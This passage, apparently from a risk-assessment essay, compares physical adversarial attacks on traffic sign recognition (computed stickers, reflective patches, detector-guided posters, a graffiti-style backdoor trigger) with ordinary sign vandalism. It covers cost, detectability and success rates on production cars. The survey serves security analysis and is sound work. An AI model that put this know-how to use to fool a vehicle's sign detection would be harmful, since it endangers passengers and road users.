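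Even obvious damage can go unreported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), at least 11 people testified at the Florida trial that they had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, but none had reported it. Other witnesses later said it had been down for days. An attacker may therefore gain less from subtlety than one would expect, at least on a quiet road.

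An attacker could also copy graffiti that people are used to seeing. *FIGhost* (2025) does this for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that a particular mark later triggers an error. The researchers scored real graffiti on traffic signs for qualities such as how common it is and how much it interferes with reading the sign. They chose a red heart in the upper half of the sign, partly because covering the center might raise suspicion. An attacker who computes a sticker's position has less freedom, because the places that affect the model most may also be the most conspicuous.

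Automated inspection may help road agencies get better at finding stickers. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes an inspection system that uses a vision-language model trained on 706 images of damaged signs and 647 of undamaged ones. Its list of damage types includes stickers that block part of a sign. Such a system could report an adversarial pattern for cleaning without recognizing it as adversarial.

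None of the sign studies described earlier measured how long an altered sign stays on a road. Some asked people how the signs look, and signs with the reflective patches by Tsuruoka and colleagues seemed almost as natural as unaltered ones. Those patches could therefore plausibly stay up longer, but this is weaker evidence that the conspicuous posters and stickers of 2017 and 2018 would.

### Singling out automated vehicles

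A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, whereas an altered one that people can still read affects only cars that depend on their cameras. This selectivity could appeal to someone who wants to discredit a carmaker or harm the passengers of a particular robotaxi service, but it doesn't help an attacker who only wants to cause a crash.

So far, the evidence for this kind of selectivity is weak. Only two of the 30 attack tests on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* succeeded, both on the same car. An attacker would have to test patterns on the target car model first.

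A legible stop sign also protects cars with an attentive driver, who can see it and brake even if the dashboard doesn't display it. The danger is greatest when nobody is watching the road, but the commercial tests did not include driverless cars. The simulated car of Wang and colleagues had no human driver, yet it always stopped for signs with the earlier stickers. If the sign had been removed, the car's detector would have had nothing to find at any distance.

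### Choosing the error or inventing a sign

Ordinary vandals can also try to cause a specific misreading, by painting a different number on a speed limit sign or covering a stop sign with a picture of another sign. Both people and cars may misread the result. A computed pattern is different because people still read the original sign. Jia and colleagues made such patterns with access to the model's weights, but their targeted signs transferred poorly to some other detectors.

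The case for a separate risk is stronger when the attacker adds a sign. A vandal can put up a stolen stop sign, but drivers will recognize it and may stop or report it. A poster that people see as street art but a car detects as a speed limit sign is harder to imitate with ordinary vandalism. The posters by Ma and colleagues made two production cars display false signs, though the group did not test whether the cars would brake.

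Ismail reports that Mobileye, which makes driving systems, combines camera data with maps built from many cars. If a sign seems new and other cars haven't obeyed it, the system gives it less weight. That would help against a false sign on a road that many of these cars use, but the system might at first give a genuine temporary sign just as little weight.

### The missing plain-sticker control

A test that compares an altered sign only with a clean one doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern. Any sticker hides part of the sign and adds edges and colors that may be rare in the training data. The RP2 group and Chen and colleagues compared their altered signs only with clean ones, not with signs that had plain stickers or paint covering the same area in the same position.

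A fuller experiment would use four versions of the sign, all with stickers of the same total area:

- plain stickers in random positions
- plain stickers in the computed positions
- stickers with the computed pattern in random positions
- stickers with the computed pattern in the computed positions

Suppose the model got the sign wrong in 10%, 45%, 15% and 75% of photographs, respectively. Moving the plain stickers to the computed positions would then raise the error rate by 35 percentage points, and replacing them with the computed pattern would raise it by another 30. An ordinary vandal would most likely produce the 10% version.

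Several studies suggest that a sticker's position matters a great deal. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* uses plain black or white stickers on Street View images of real signs. A single sticker made the LISA-CNN classifier mislabel some signs, with up to 90% confidence in the wrong label. The researchers also found positions for one or two stickers that worked on every sign they tested. But they searched for these positions, and LISA-CNN is unusually easy to fool, so the result doesn't show how often a randomly placed sticker would cause an error.

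*Adversarial Sticker* (2021) also computes where to paste a sticker. This lowered a detector's mean average precision from 0.82 to 0.23 on images from TT100K, a collection of Chinese street scenes. The researchers then put a sticker on a real "Speed Limit 100" sign, which the detector labeled as a limit of 40 or 30.

The hand-placed black rectangles in Woitschek and Schneider's digital test also control for the pattern but not the position. Ma and colleagues used a better control for posters. They generated pictures from the same prompts without guidance from a detector, and these fooled detectors far less often than the guided pictures did.

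Chen and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that detectors tolerate ordinary damage. They show four unusual stop signs from COCO, three of which their detector found with 99% confidence and one with 64%. The set illustrates a foreign language and the effects of weather as well as defacement, though all four signs are sometimes taken for defaced ones. In the paper's discussion, Chen and colleagues contradict the caption by writing that the detector "sees something else" in these images. The caption is probably right, since it gives the confidence for each sign.

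Four hand-picked photographs are weak evidence about graffiti in general. Even if they were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The detector had also trained on COCO, possibly on these same images.

### Cost, skill, detectability and reach

The table compares what an attacker needs with the evidence of the effect from tests and records. Materials are cheap in every case, so the main difference in what an attacker needs is the work of computing a pattern and testing it on the intended car.

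| Method | Cost and skill | How easily people detect it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking down or stealing a sign | Simple tools, no technical skill | Obvious, but witnesses may not report it | All drivers, and cars without another record of the sign |
| Covering a sign or pasting another over it | A bag or an ordinary print | A bag is obvious; a convincing false sign is less so | People and cars alike |
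| Plain stickers | Almost free; a search for the best position needs a model | Visible, but common on signs | Some models in tests with chosen positions |
| Computed stickers | Cheap to print, but computing them takes expertise and a suitable model | Visible, and people can still read the sign | Worked in 2 of 30 tests on production cars |
| Reflective patches | About $2 to $21 of material, plus a model's confidence scores | Hard to notice by day, bright under a flashlight | Cars with headlights on; at least 60% success on two production cars |
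| Text-to-image posters | Cheap to print, but need an image model and a detector's weights | Can pass for street art or advertising | False signs in 97% of passes by two production cars |

Unlike a wrench, an adversarial pattern can be shared as a file, so once someone finds one that works on a popular car, others can print it without any expertise. They would still have to put up each copy, and the pattern would work only on cars with vulnerable software, which the manufacturer could update.
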